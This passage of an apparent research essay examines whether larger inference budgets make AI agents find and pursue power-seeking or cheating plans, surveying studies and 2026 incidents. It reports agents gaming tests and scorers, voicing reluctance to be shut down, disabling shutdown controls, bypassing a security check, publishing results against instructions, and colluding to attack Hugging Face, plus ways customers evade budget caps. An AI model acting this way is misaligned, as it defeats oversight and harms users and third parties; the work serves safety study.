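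The success rate can change even more abruptly as a single run gets longer. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, examines the individual tasks underneath the smooth average curves described earlier. It finds that the number of tokens an agent needs to succeed at a given task varies rather little on a logarithmic scale, and that this distinguishes longer runs from a larger number of separate runs. The paper approximates each task's success rate with an S-shaped curve and a random-walk model, in which the agent gains and loses ground until it reaches a solution. The agent is very unlikely to reach one early, but most runs that succeed do so at around the same length.

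If the spread were half as wide as for independent samples, raising the chance from 10% to 99% would require only a $\sqrt{44}$-fold, or about 6.6-fold, increase in the budget. A developer who started at 10% would pass 99% after doubling the budget three times.

Small tests may not reveal where such a step lies. Jorgensen and colleagues could tell successive generations of models apart with just 20 runs that stopped at 1 million tokens, while their full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve. A small test might therefore show that one model is better than another without showing whether the better model can find the one plan that worries testers.

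Small tests would have missed a real ability in AISI's 32-step exercise, an attack on a simulated company network, because no model has completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI found that a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts and was also the first model to complete the seven-step exercise. Testers who stopped at 10 million tokens would have seen Mythos Preview fail the 32-step exercise every time.

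Extra compute alone was not enough, however. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed an average of 16 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview, and never finished the whole exercise. So $N_d$ can differ greatly between models.

The exercise also shows how a modest improvement on each step can look like a large jump in ability. If an agent gets each of 32 steps right 90% of the time, it completes the whole sequence in only 3% of runs. At 96% per step, that rises to 27% of runs, and at 98%, to 52%. The same would apply to an elaborate plan to gain power if every step had to go right. But AISI's networks were small and undefended, and the agents started with access to them, so we should expect lower completion rates against a company that defends itself.

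Longer tasks may have even higher thresholds. AISI cites MirrorCode, a test from the research organisation Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. On tasks that would take an engineer weeks, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

### A network that plans better when it has to wait

AISI's agents can use extra tokens to try things and see what happens. A small network that plays Sokoban can find better plans with extra thinking even when it learns nothing new about the outside world. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one bad push can make the level impossible to finish.

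*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studied a network of 1.29 million parameters, far fewer than a language model has. The network runs its layers three times before each move and carries its internal state over to the next. The researchers added thinking steps at the start of a level, during which the player stays still while the network receives the same picture again and updates its internal state. Six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7% without any change to the weights, although more than 16 lowered it slightly. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirmed the benefit for a similar agent on 1,000 medium and 1,000 hard levels.

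Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the network's plan grew longer and more accurate during the thinking steps. They identified the plan by training simple models, called probes, to predict from the network's internal state which way it would push each box. When they altered that state to match a different direction, the network's moves often changed too, so the network does use this plan.

The extra time helped most on levels with long solutions. The network solved some levels only when given six thinking steps. Without those steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. With them, it gave up this quick reward for a plan that could finish the level. A weak search tends to miss such detours, and many power-seeking plans depend on them. Nothing in Sokoban corresponds to seizing power, so the experiment shows only that more run-time compute can favour longer-sighted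 plans.

The network had even learned to get more thinking time. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although it lost points for every step. Its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times, and when the researchers gave it six thinking steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. They concluded that training had encouraged the habit because it gives the network time to plan. So although the computation per move was fixed, the network could use more of it on an important decision by making extra moves first. An agent can do this whenever a delay does it little harm.

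It is unclear whether this network searches in the usual sense. Taufeeque and colleagues found no good evidence that it compares several complete plans and picks the best, so there is no number of candidates to put into the sampling bound. They also adapted the network to larger puzzles and tested it on a series of long zig-zag levels. It solved all of them up to 15 by 15 squares and failed from 16 by 16 onwards, however many thinking steps it had. For the levels it failed, $N_d$ does not exist, and extra compute alone will not unlock a solution.

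### Spending a fortune on a few tasks

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) describes how a large overhang might appear in practice. Training a bigger model means paying for better performance on every task, whereas someone who adds compute at run time can choose which tasks to improve. They could use 100,000 times the usual amount of compute on a few important tasks and, in Ord's words, "suddenly operate at the level of a new tier of model".

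Ord offers a rule of thumb for how much this is worth. Measured in factors of ten, or orders of magnitude,

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{pre-training compute} + 0.7 \times \text{inference scale-up}.$$

Under this rule, a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute is equivalent to about a 3,000-fold increase (3.5 orders of magnitude) in training compute. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Ord, pre-training compute grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. At that rate, a 3,000-fold increase would take five years.

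This is a problem for laws that use training compute to identify dangerous systems. The EU AI Act uses a threshold of $10^{25}$ operations, and a US executive order used $10^{26}$. In Ord's example, a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations performs like one trained with $10^{27}$ when it is given 10,000 times more inference compute. Ruiloba Portilla notes that MIRI's governance team has proposed an international ban on training runs above $10^{24}$ operations. The model in Ord's example would be legal even under this much stricter rule.

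The same holds for a developer who relies on weak search. Millions of ordinary users may stay within a safe budget while one wealthy user far exceeds it. The average budget would hardly change, so it is a poor indicator of whether anyone has reached $N_d$.

Ord's main reservation is that many ways of using extra inference compute hit plateaus. He doubts that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual compute could make good use of most of it. But he also thinks developers are quickly raising these limits. OpenAI showed its reasoning model o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model at the time. Since these are different models, the comparison does not show that o1-mini could have made good use of that much compute.

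### Reasons to expect a small or gradual overhang

If a system needs a lot of compute to do something dangerous, fewer copies of it can do so at once. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chips used to train a leading model can run millions of copies of it. If each copy needs 100 times as much inference compute, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies. At 100,000 times as much, a million copies become ten. A developer therefore cannot use the same chips at once to exploit both the overhang considered here and the one that worried Sandberg and Bostrom.

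High inference costs also make stealing a model's weights less useful, because the thief still has to pay to run it. If the first systems to match human workers cost more than the workers' wages, people may have some time to study them before companies use them widely.

But cost protects us less if only the search is expensive. One copy might spend 10 million dollars to find a plan and write it down, and other copies could then carry it out on ordinary budgets. Chess players similarly prepare an opening with a powerful computer and play it from memory. The limit on copies protects better against plans that need deep search at every step, such as those where defenders keep changing their response.

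Another reason is that each improvement takes more compute than the last. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that computer scientists often treat such exponential growth in required resources as a sign that a problem is intractable.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents also eventually need more and more tokens for each further gain. It measured their progress on four benchmarks in Elo points, the chess rating scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Independent sampling gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, because ten times as many samples are ten times as likely to include the best one. The agents kept improving throughout the measured range, but their rate of improvement peaked and then declined. Beyond a certain length, a longer run gained less than independent sampling would have.

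Someone with a very large budget should therefore divide it among many runs instead of using it all on one. The chance of finding a dangerous plan would then rise 44-fold, following the formula for independent samples rather than the steeper curve of a single run. This rise is more gradual, but 44 is still small compared with a gap of 100,000.

Plateaus are a better reason for optimism, because a larger budget no longer helps once a model reaches one. A participant in *COT scaling implies slower takeoff speeds*, a forum discussion, compares a model to a person who has spent 20 years failing to solve a problem that a more capable person could solve in a month. The first person probably won't solve it in 40 years either. The analogy seems fair for problems that require a missing idea, like the larger zig-zag levels in Sokoban. It fits less well when the solver has a small chance of success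 on each new attempt and can tell when it has succeeded.

A forum commenter who discussed OpenAI's GPT-5 guessed that vast amounts of inference might bring forward capabilities by 6 to 12 months, far less than the five years implied by Ord's rule, and at a cost that would make them rather impractical. The commenter argued that there is less left to gain because GPT-5 already reasons at length on its high setting. Ord's rule also assumes that the exchange rate between training and inference holds over the whole range, which it will not if performance levels off. The shorter estimate seems more plausible for average ability, but it is only a guess. We also can't infer much from it about whether a larger budget would unlock a particular plan, since a system might need only slightly more ability to find that plan.

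Not all growth in token use is overhang. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates using more compute on the same task from taking on larger tasks, which need more compute anyway. An agent that uses 100 times as many tokens because its job is 100 times as long may be searching no harder at each decision. It makes more decisions, so it has more chances to come across a power-seeking plan, but it has not become able to find plans that were previously far out of reach.

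Developers may also get a warning, because some dangerous plans are easier to find than others. Suppose the shortest such plans, such as copying a password for later use, take four exact steps and the longest take nine. A blind planner with 10,000 samples already has a 63% chance of finding any given four-step plan, and each tenfold increase in the budget gives it the same chance of finding a plan one step longer. An operator who raises the budget slowly should therefore see minor abuses before serious ones, but one who multiplies it by 100,000 overnight would move from four-step plans to nine-step plans without seeing the ones in between.

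Even then, the planner has to prefer the dangerous plan to every other plan it has found, and a larger search also finds better honest plans. Suppose the scores of honest plans follow a bell curve, and the dangerous eight-step plan scores five standard deviations above their average. With 10,000 samples, the planner has only a 0.3% chance of finding an honest plan that scores higher. But it needs about 69 million samples for an even chance of finding the dangerous plan, and by then it should have found about 20 honest plans that score higher. If the dangerous plan scored six standard deviations above the average, there would be only a 7% chance that any honest plan among the 69 million samples scored higher.

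So a dangerous plan that is hard to find must also be exceptionally rewarding, or the planner will pass it over. Power might be that rewarding if it lets an agent reach outcomes that no honest plan can. It probably isn't for an easy task with a natural upper limit on success, such as moving a cup, because an honest plan can already score close to the maximum. The bell curve is a convenient assumption, and real scores may be distributed quite differently so far from the average.

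The agent must then carry the plan out. The chance that it gains power through a given plan is

$$P(\text{finds it}) \times P(\text{chooses it, if found}) \times P(\text{succeeds, if chosen}).$$

A larger search can bring the first factor, the chance of finding the plan, close to 1. If the agent would then choose the plan in one case out of 20 and succeed in one attempt out of ten, its overall chance of success is still at most 1 in 200 per opportunity. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in a thousand similar and independent opportunities is above 99%, so a product with many users needs much lower figures. More compute can also raise the last factor, the chance that an attempt succeeds. AISI's agents completed more of the network attack when they had more tokens.

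## Whether more compute makes agents seek power or only makes them more able

Extra compute makes dangerous plans easier to find and often easier to carry out, but its effect on whether an agent chooses them is less clear. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) distinguishes capability, what a model can do, from propensity, what it tends to choose. A planner that is harmless only because its search is weak already has the propensity to choose dangerous plans. A planner that would reject them stays safe with any amount of compute, unless the extra compute also changes what it prefers.

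More compute is unlikely to change an explicit planner's goals, because its objective is a fixed formula. Examining a thousand more candidates cannot alter how it ranks two predicted outcomes, though it may rank a plan differently if it looks further ahead and predicts a different outcome. Language models have no separate objective of this kind. Each sentence of a model's reasoning can influence the next, so by the end of a long run the model may be more or less likely to choose a plan that breaks a rule than it was at the start.

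### Three possible effects

With a larger compute budget, an agent may simply find more harmful options while remaining as willing as before to take them. If so, misbehaviour should become more common where the harmful option is hard to find, and stay about as common where it is obvious.

Extra compute may also help an agent foresee harm and avoid it. If so, misbehaviour should become rarer even when the harmful option is easy for the agent to find. But foresight helps only if the agent gives weight to the harm, or at least to getting caught. An agent that gives weight only to getting caught may drop the harmful plans that are likely to be detected and keep the others.

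Long runs may instead make an agent less coherent, so that it loses track of its instructions and its failures vary more from run to run. This would disrupt elaborate plans most, because they need every step to go right. But accidents would become more likely, and the agent might forget an instruction that forbade something dangerous.

These effects can offset one another. Suppose an agent finds a harmful option in 10% of runs and takes it in 40% of those, so it misbehaves in 4% of all runs. If a larger compute budget raises the chance of finding the option to 50% and changes nothing else, the agent misbehaves in 20% of runs. If better foresight also lowers the chance of taking the option to 8%, the agent still misbehaves in only 4% of runs. An experiment that recorded only misbehaviour would then show no effect, even though the agent found the option five times as often and was a fifth as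 likely to take it once found.

### Cheating at different levels of effort

Most of the relevant experiments are about cheating, which is easier to measure than power-seeking. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested how much cheating depends on finding an opportunity. Five models played the word game Wordle on a computer that also held a file with the solution. The researchers hid the file at six levels of difficulty, from trivially accessible to encrypted and buried among many folders, and ran each model 30 times per level. Models cheated less as the file became harder to find. Two models cheated in every run at the easiest level and in none at the others.

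Those two models were clearly willing to cheat, which suggests that they failed to find the file once it was hidden. That would be the kind of safety weak search provides. But some models may have left the file alone because an encrypted file looks more forbidden than one lying in the open. The researchers varied the difficulty of cheating but not the compute budget, so we can only guess that more compute would have brought the cheating back.

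Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, varied the amount of reasoning. They count an action as specification gaming if it scores well but the model's developers or users did not intend it. In one of their eight settings, a model records sales on the last day of the quarter and can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale. In another, it has to summarise several articles, one of which is missing, and can pass a loose automatic check by making up a summary of the missing one.

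Six models attempted the tasks at low and high reasoning effort, which meant 2,480 and 16,000 reasoning tokens for some models and the provider's own named settings for others. All six gamed their tasks more at high effort, though the error bars overlapped for three. If effort made no difference, all six would lean this way by chance about one time in 64. That figure assumes the models' results are independent, but they aren't entirely, because all six models faced the same tasks.

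The researchers had predicted that more reasoning should make models reconsider if they cheat on instinct and reason in broadly good ways, but should make them cheat more if they cheat on purpose. The results support both predictions to some extent. Every model cheated less at high reasoning effort in at least one setting. In the sales task, the Claude models cheated less at high effort, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated more. The two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest rates of cheating with reasoning switched off, so for them a little reasoning reduced cheating and a lot of reasoning partly reversed that reduction.

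Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues designed many of the tasks so that cheating took little skill, so ability alone probably doesn't explain the increase. The increase is at least weak evidence that reasoning can also affect whether a model chooses to cheat. But a model may need some reasoning to notice that the automatic check is loose, and the researchers did not separately record whether a model noticed the opportunity and whether it took it.

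Training made a bigger difference than effort. In four pairs of open models, the version with additional reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, gamed its tasks between 32% and 170% more often than its predecessor. The average increase was 43% in the non-coding settings and 301% in the coding ones. Training a model to make better use of a large compute budget may therefore also change its disposition, and a comparison between an old model on short runs and a new one on long runs will include both changes.

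### What an effort setting controls

Effort settings are an imperfect measure of compute. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested eight models on four benchmarks and found that higher effort often raised overall success, but that models could fail tasks they had solved at lower effort. With reasoning off, agents often took more steps to compensate, so a low setting does not guarantee that an agent uses less compute. Providers also do not specify what each level controls.

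*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) also found that the thinking budget a user requests poorly predicts how much the model thinks. It tested seven models for biases known from human psychology, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts an estimate towards it. These biases did not reliably shrink as the models reasoned for longer. Anchoring was as strong at the highest level of reasoning as with none, though a small change to the prompt did affect it.

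This is a reason to doubt that extra reasoning automatically gives a model better foresight. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found simple tasks on which longer reasoning made models worse. In one, they told models that somebody had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant mathematics, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 almost always answered correctly without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% as it reasoned longer. Its reasoning often returned to the irrelevant details after considering the simple answer.

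### Longer reasoning and self-preservation

Gema and colleagues also tested models on 15 sets of questions related to AI safety. One set, Survival Instinct, includes a question about how the model feels about its developers' decision to unplug it in favour of a better assistant. The model can answer that it is okay with the decision or that it is not. The researchers asked for different amounts of reasoning and plotted the answers against the number of tokens the model actually used.

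Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being turned off in 60% of answers with the least reasoning and 47% with the most. Acceptance rose slightly for OpenAI's o3, from 72% to 76%, and stayed at about 71–72% for DeepSeek R1. Without extended reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any preference about its survival. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it often expressed reluctance to stop but questioned whether this preference was real or simulated.

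A fall of 13 percentage points is large enough to take seriously, and it occurred without any change to the model's weights. But Gema and colleagues focused on this set of questions because it showed a clear pattern. Most of the other safety results were flat or noisy, and Sonnet 4 was the only model whose Survival Instinct answers consistently got worse. The questions also test what a model writes, which may differ from what it does. A model can write that it doesn't want to be switched off and then do nothing to prevent it, or write that it doesn't mind and still disable a shutdown control that stands in the way of its task.

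### Whether long runs become less coherent

Even if an agent chooses a harmful plan, it may not pursue the plan consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured consistency by giving a model the same question many times, usually at least 30. They divided its errors into bias, the part that stays the same across attempts, and variance, the part that changes. Error-incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

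$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i (\text{bias}_i^2 + \text{variance}_i)},$$

where $i$ runs over the questions. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an incoherence of 0. If its errors average out completely, its incoherence is 1.

The researchers tested Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and some of the same safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. This is partly because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still more incoherent, with little difference in accuracy.

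A larger budget does not necessarily make agents incoherent. When Hägele and colleagues set larger reasoning budgets on the science questions, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may be a symptom of incoherence rather than its cause. The researchers suspect that larger budgets help because models can go back and correct mistakes. They got a similar improvement by averaging several answers from o4-mini, which reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers. An agent acting in the world often can't average several attempts, because it can't undo the first one.

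Incoherence is also variance's share of the error, so it can rise even if consistent misbehaviour does not fall. If the squared bias and the variance are both 0.1, incoherence is 50%. If the variance then rises to 0.3 on a longer task while the squared bias, which is the consistent part of the error, stays at 0.1, incoherence rises to 75%.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to look like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This seems plausible for ordinary tasks. But they believe that none of their own tasks had a seriously misspecified objective, and they say consistent errors could come to dominate where the objective is wrong. The argument about power-seeking concerns those cases. An agent can also pursue the same goal in two runs that look quite different, for instance by copying a password in one and leaving a program running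 in the other.

### Willingness can change at the same budget

Some influences on an agent's choices are stronger than its compute budget. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave ten models seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, an agent could avoid a budget shortfall by taking another team's credits without approval. In another, it could keep a training run going by disabling the controls that were about to shut it down. The researchers tested each model on each task under eight conditions, three times per condition, for a total of 1,680 runs.

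Agents took such shortcuts in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases, taking shortcuts in about 17% of their runs, compared with about 2% for the other models. The rate rose most, by 15.7 percentage points, when the researchers blocked the official procedure so that an agent could finish only by taking the shortcut. Telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect.

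*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found a similar pattern across 13 models. Models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only while an honest solution remains within reach. If so, extra compute could reduce cheating by helping the agent find an honest solution first, but on an impossible task it would only give the agent more time to look for shortcuts after honest approaches have failed.

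A failing run may also make a model more willing to cheat. *Breaking Bad* (2026) identified a pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a task going badly. On coding tasks with faulty tests, the model cheated 97% of the time. When the researchers weakened this pattern as the model ran, the rate fell to 39%. They had not stopped the model from finding the cheat, so the drop looks like a change in willingness. Long, unsuccessful runs may strengthen the same pattern, though this is a conjecture. If they do, a larger compute budget could make an agent more willing to cheat just by keeping it at a hopeless task.

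An agent's behavior can also depend on what happened earlier in a run. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents worked on one problem and then got a new one. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference mostly disappeared (39% against 32%). An agent that runs longer has more chances to see cheating succeed, so it may behave worse later in the run than a short test would suggest.

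### Two incidents in 2026

Long-running agents have already taken serious actions that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction. This one often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways out of its restricted environment. In one case it spent an hour getting past a restriction and then published its results on a public website, although its user had told it to share them only inside the company. The task came from a benchmark whose own instructions asked for public posting, so the model had conflicting instructions.

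In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a security check blocked the attempt, the model worked around the check and explained this in its comments to the user.

OpenAI argues that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions, which fits the idea of a wider search. But it also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to remember better kept them within their instructions for longer. Some of the misbehaviour may therefore have been a loss of coherence. These cases do not isolate the effect of the budget because OpenAI changed the model, its training and the length of its runs together. The company also did not report how often the same model misbehaved on short runs.

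The second incident took place in July 2026 during a test of hacking skills at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another made contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some took part even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task.

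At most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched joined the attack, but the vast majority of those active on the shared message board at the time did. Agents willing to take part may have mainly lacked contact with the others, much as a planner may lack only the right candidate plan. Contact may also have made them more willing, as seeing an accepted cheat did in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*.

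The incident had other causes besides long runs. Mistakes in the test made many agents' tasks impossible, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also found that blocking the honest route increased misbehaviour the most. At least one model involved was unusually persistent. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which an agent working alone would have had no reason to do. METR had about 1,300 transcripts but no comparison group that did the same tasks on a smaller budget. It also relied heavily on its own, often unreliable, AI agents to analyse the transcripts.

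According to the news site The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to investigate the "motives" behind such incidents and how training and deployment produced them. Investigating incidents after the fact would help separate ability from disposition, but it cannot replace an experiment that changes only the amount of compute.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have varied the search budget of a planner with an explicit world model and measured how often it seeks power. Such a planner would be a good subject because experimenters can record every candidate plan it considers. They could measure how often it finds a power-seeking plan and, separately, how often it chooses one it has found.

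The experiment would need a simulated world with resources to acquire, permissions to obtain and an operator who can switch the planner off. Every task would have an honest solution and a power-seeking shortcut, as in *Instrumental Choices*. In some versions, the experimenters would block the honest solution or make the shortcut useless. They would keep the weights and objective fixed and raise the number of candidates from, say, 100 to a million. They would vary the planning horizon separately.

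They should also insert a power-seeking plan by hand among the candidates. In the eight-step example, a planner with 10,000 samples would need about 10,000 searches on average to find the dangerous plan once. If the plan is already among the candidates, a single search shows whether the planner would choose it.

| If a larger budget mainly brings | Plan the planner must find itself | Plan inserted by hand | Repeated runs |
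|---|---|---|---|
| Wider search | Planner picks it more often | Planner picks it about as often as before | About as varied as before |
| Better foresight | Planner finds it more often but rejects more of what it finds | Planner picks it less often, if the objective penalises the harm | More alike |
| Less coherence | Planner seldom carries it through | Planner picks it erratically | More varied |

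An inserted plan can also lose because a larger search has found a better honest plan, so the experimenters would need to record both plans' scores. They should run the planner with a perfect simulator as well as with a learned world model, so that prediction errors do not distort the result. They would need roughly 430 runs at each budget to have an 80% chance of telling a 5% rate of power-seeking from a 10% rate, which takes little compute for a small simulated planner.

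If the objective ignored harm and gave the power-seeking plan the highest score, the planner would choose it by definition. The experiment is informative only if the objectives resemble those that engineers write. We could then learn how often power-seeking scores higher than the best honest plan, and whether that changes as the search grows.

Language-model agents need a separate test, because their willingness to seek power may change during a run. Experimenters could give isolated copies of one model the same solvable tasks, cap the total number of tokens and record how many each copy used. They could then offer each copy the same obvious shortcut, either early or late in its run. If agents took the late offer more often, the run itself would have made them more willing, since finding the shortcut took no extra search. Experimenters could also test fresh agents given only the earlier agents'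 notes, to measure how much of the change came from the long conversation and how much from the state of the task.

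## Why developers raise search budgets

A developer worried about what a planner might find can limit the planner's search budget, often by changing a single number in the settings. Keeping the budget low is harder, because a small budget makes the product worse, particularly at the jobs that pay best, and customers can switch to a rival that allows more search.

### What a cap costs

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how much of recent AI progress came with higher spending at run time. Using benchmark scores and archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025, they compared the overall trend in scores with the trend at a fixed cost of running the benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, progress at a fixed cost was about half as fast as overall progress. The difference was much smaller for competition mathematics and for SWE-bench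 Verified, a set of real programming problems. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning improved those skills without directly raising the cost of running the models.

So a developer who had frozen spending per question in 2024 might have kept most of the progress in programming but only half of the progress in science. This estimate is rough because expensive models also differ from cheap ones in size and training. A cap on computation would probably have slowed progress more than a cap on spending, because the same amount of money buys more computation every year.

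Extra tokens cost little compared with an expert's wages. On AISI's short cyber tasks, the best models' 80% horizon (the length of task, in expert time, that they complete 80% of the time) was about 2 hours with the smaller token budget and 14 hours with the larger one. An expert paid 100 dollars an hour would charge 200 dollars for the shorter task and 1,400 dollars for the longer one. Runs with the larger budget cost about 10 dollars on average, so few businesses would accept the smaller budget to save money.

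A cap also protects least on long tasks. Ord suggests that extra inference compute helps most with tasks that take people a long time and methodical reasoning to solve. Useful plans for such tasks are probably long too. In the exact-step example, a budget large enough for a seven-step task also gives the planner about a one in four chance of finding the eight-step dangerous plan. A developer who moves from short tasks to long ones therefore has to give up either the new product or most of the safety margin.

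Some caps on search budgets sacrifice almost no performance. AISI's models gained very little on medical advice from longer runs, so a developer could limit those runs without users objecting. But developers also had little commercial reason to raise that budget.

### How fast compute gets cheaper

Published estimates of how much cheaper AI gets to run each year range from 7% to a factor of several hundred or more. They differ so much mainly because researchers hold different things fixed.

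Epoch AI tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that reaches a given benchmark score. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score, and Ruiloba Portilla quotes a median of 50. He did a similar calculation for the cost of running the whole Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. That cost depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as their price, and it fell by a median factor of 73 a year. This estimate is not robust, however. When he gave more weight to the better-fitting trends, it jumped to 32,000 because o1, an expensive early reasoning model, had distorted one score threshold. Without that threshold, it was 27.

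Gundlach and colleagues also counted all the tokens a model uses, but found that the cost of reaching a given score fell only five- to tenfold a year. They attribute the difference from Epoch AI's figures partly to this counting method, and partly to covering a later period and many more models. On GPQA-Diamond, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. *The Price of Progress* attributes about threefold a year to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which draws on the same data, attributes about 1.3-fold to cheaper hardware.

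Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, gives the lowest estimates of how fast prices are falling. From January 2025 to July 2026, the list price of a given model fell by about 7% a year. The price per token of a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. All of that 40% decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. Half of it occurred in two months of 2025, and Zhu's index did not fall from January to July 2026.

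The last column of the table shows how long each cost would take to fall 10,000-fold, the safety margin in the eight-step example. This assumes that the rates continue, which is doubtful for the fastest rates and extremely unlikely for the slowest.

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Fall per year | Years to fall 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiloba Portilla | Score on the Artificial Analysis index | 73-fold | 2.1 |
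| Epoch AI, median | Benchmark score, price per token | 50-fold | 2.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score, cost of the whole benchmark | 5- to 10-fold | 4 to 5.7 |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | Capability, list price per token | 40% | 18 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Amount of computation | 1.3-fold | 35 |
| Zhu, same model | The model itself | 7% | about 130 |

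The estimates in the first four rows assume that the buyer can change models. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA-Diamond in March 2023, at $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, scored 53% at $0.12 per million tokens. The price fell about 300-fold, but nobody could run GPT-4 itself 300 times as long for the same money. METR (2026) also points out that the cost of reaching a score is finite only for a model that can reach it. We therefore cannot infer from a falling price whether an older model would have reached the same score with more compute.

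Compute overhang, as used here, concerns one system with fixed weights, so the last two rows are more relevant to it. If only hardware gets cheaper, by a factor of 1.3 a year, the same money buys about 14 times as much search after ten years. That uses up little more than one of the four factors of ten in the planner's margin. The price of a single model can fall much faster. GPT-3 went from 60 dollars per million tokens to 20 in less than ten months. What a developer pays to run its own models may also fall by more than its list prices do. Even so, cheaper compute alone would probably take many years to undo a wide margin for a system that nobody replaces.

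When developers replace a model, a cap carried over to the new one may restrict it much less. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. A limit of 5 million tokens would have ruled out that result in April and allowed it eight months later. The cost fell only threefold because each token had become more expensive, so a limit in dollars would have weakened less than a limit in tokens.

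It is less certain whether completed work has become cheaper. In November 2026, Zhu withdrew an earlier finding about the price per task because the margins of error were all wide enough that the price may not have changed. His token counts came from a single measurement in summer 2026, which he had to apply to every earlier month. He cites a newer Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, but says he cannot test it with his data.

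Search has become cheaper, but the cost of running the most capable models has risen. Gundlach and colleagues found that it rose 3- to 18-fold a year because developers made models bigger and had them reason for longer. More chips are also available. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year.

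### Selling more search

Many developers now sell larger search budgets as part of the product. Users of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can choose how much effort a model puts into an answer. Zhu notes that a model's posted price per token is the same at every effort setting. Higher settings usually use more tokens, so the developer earns more when the model searches longer. Developers can also charge explicitly for more search. Ord reported in early 2025 that OpenAI charged ten times as much for access to the version that used the most inference compute.

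Rankings also put pressure on developers to raise search budgets. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first on its index, with the model at its strongest setting. A developer that kept a low cap would be competing on a small budget against rivals using their largest. Newer models can generally use more tokens before their scores flatten, so the highest setting worth selling has also been rising.

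Developers also design models to make inference cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla found that they increasingly choose models smaller than the size that makes the best use of their training compute, and train them on more text. Relative to that size, models shrank by about half every 15 months. A smaller model costs less per token, so its users can run more search on the same budget.

Customers can also get around a cap on individual runs by asking a model for a thousand separate plans, scoring them with their own program and using the best. The developer may see only ordinary requests, each well within the cap. A limit on each account's total use would catch this, unless the customer spreads the requests over several accounts.

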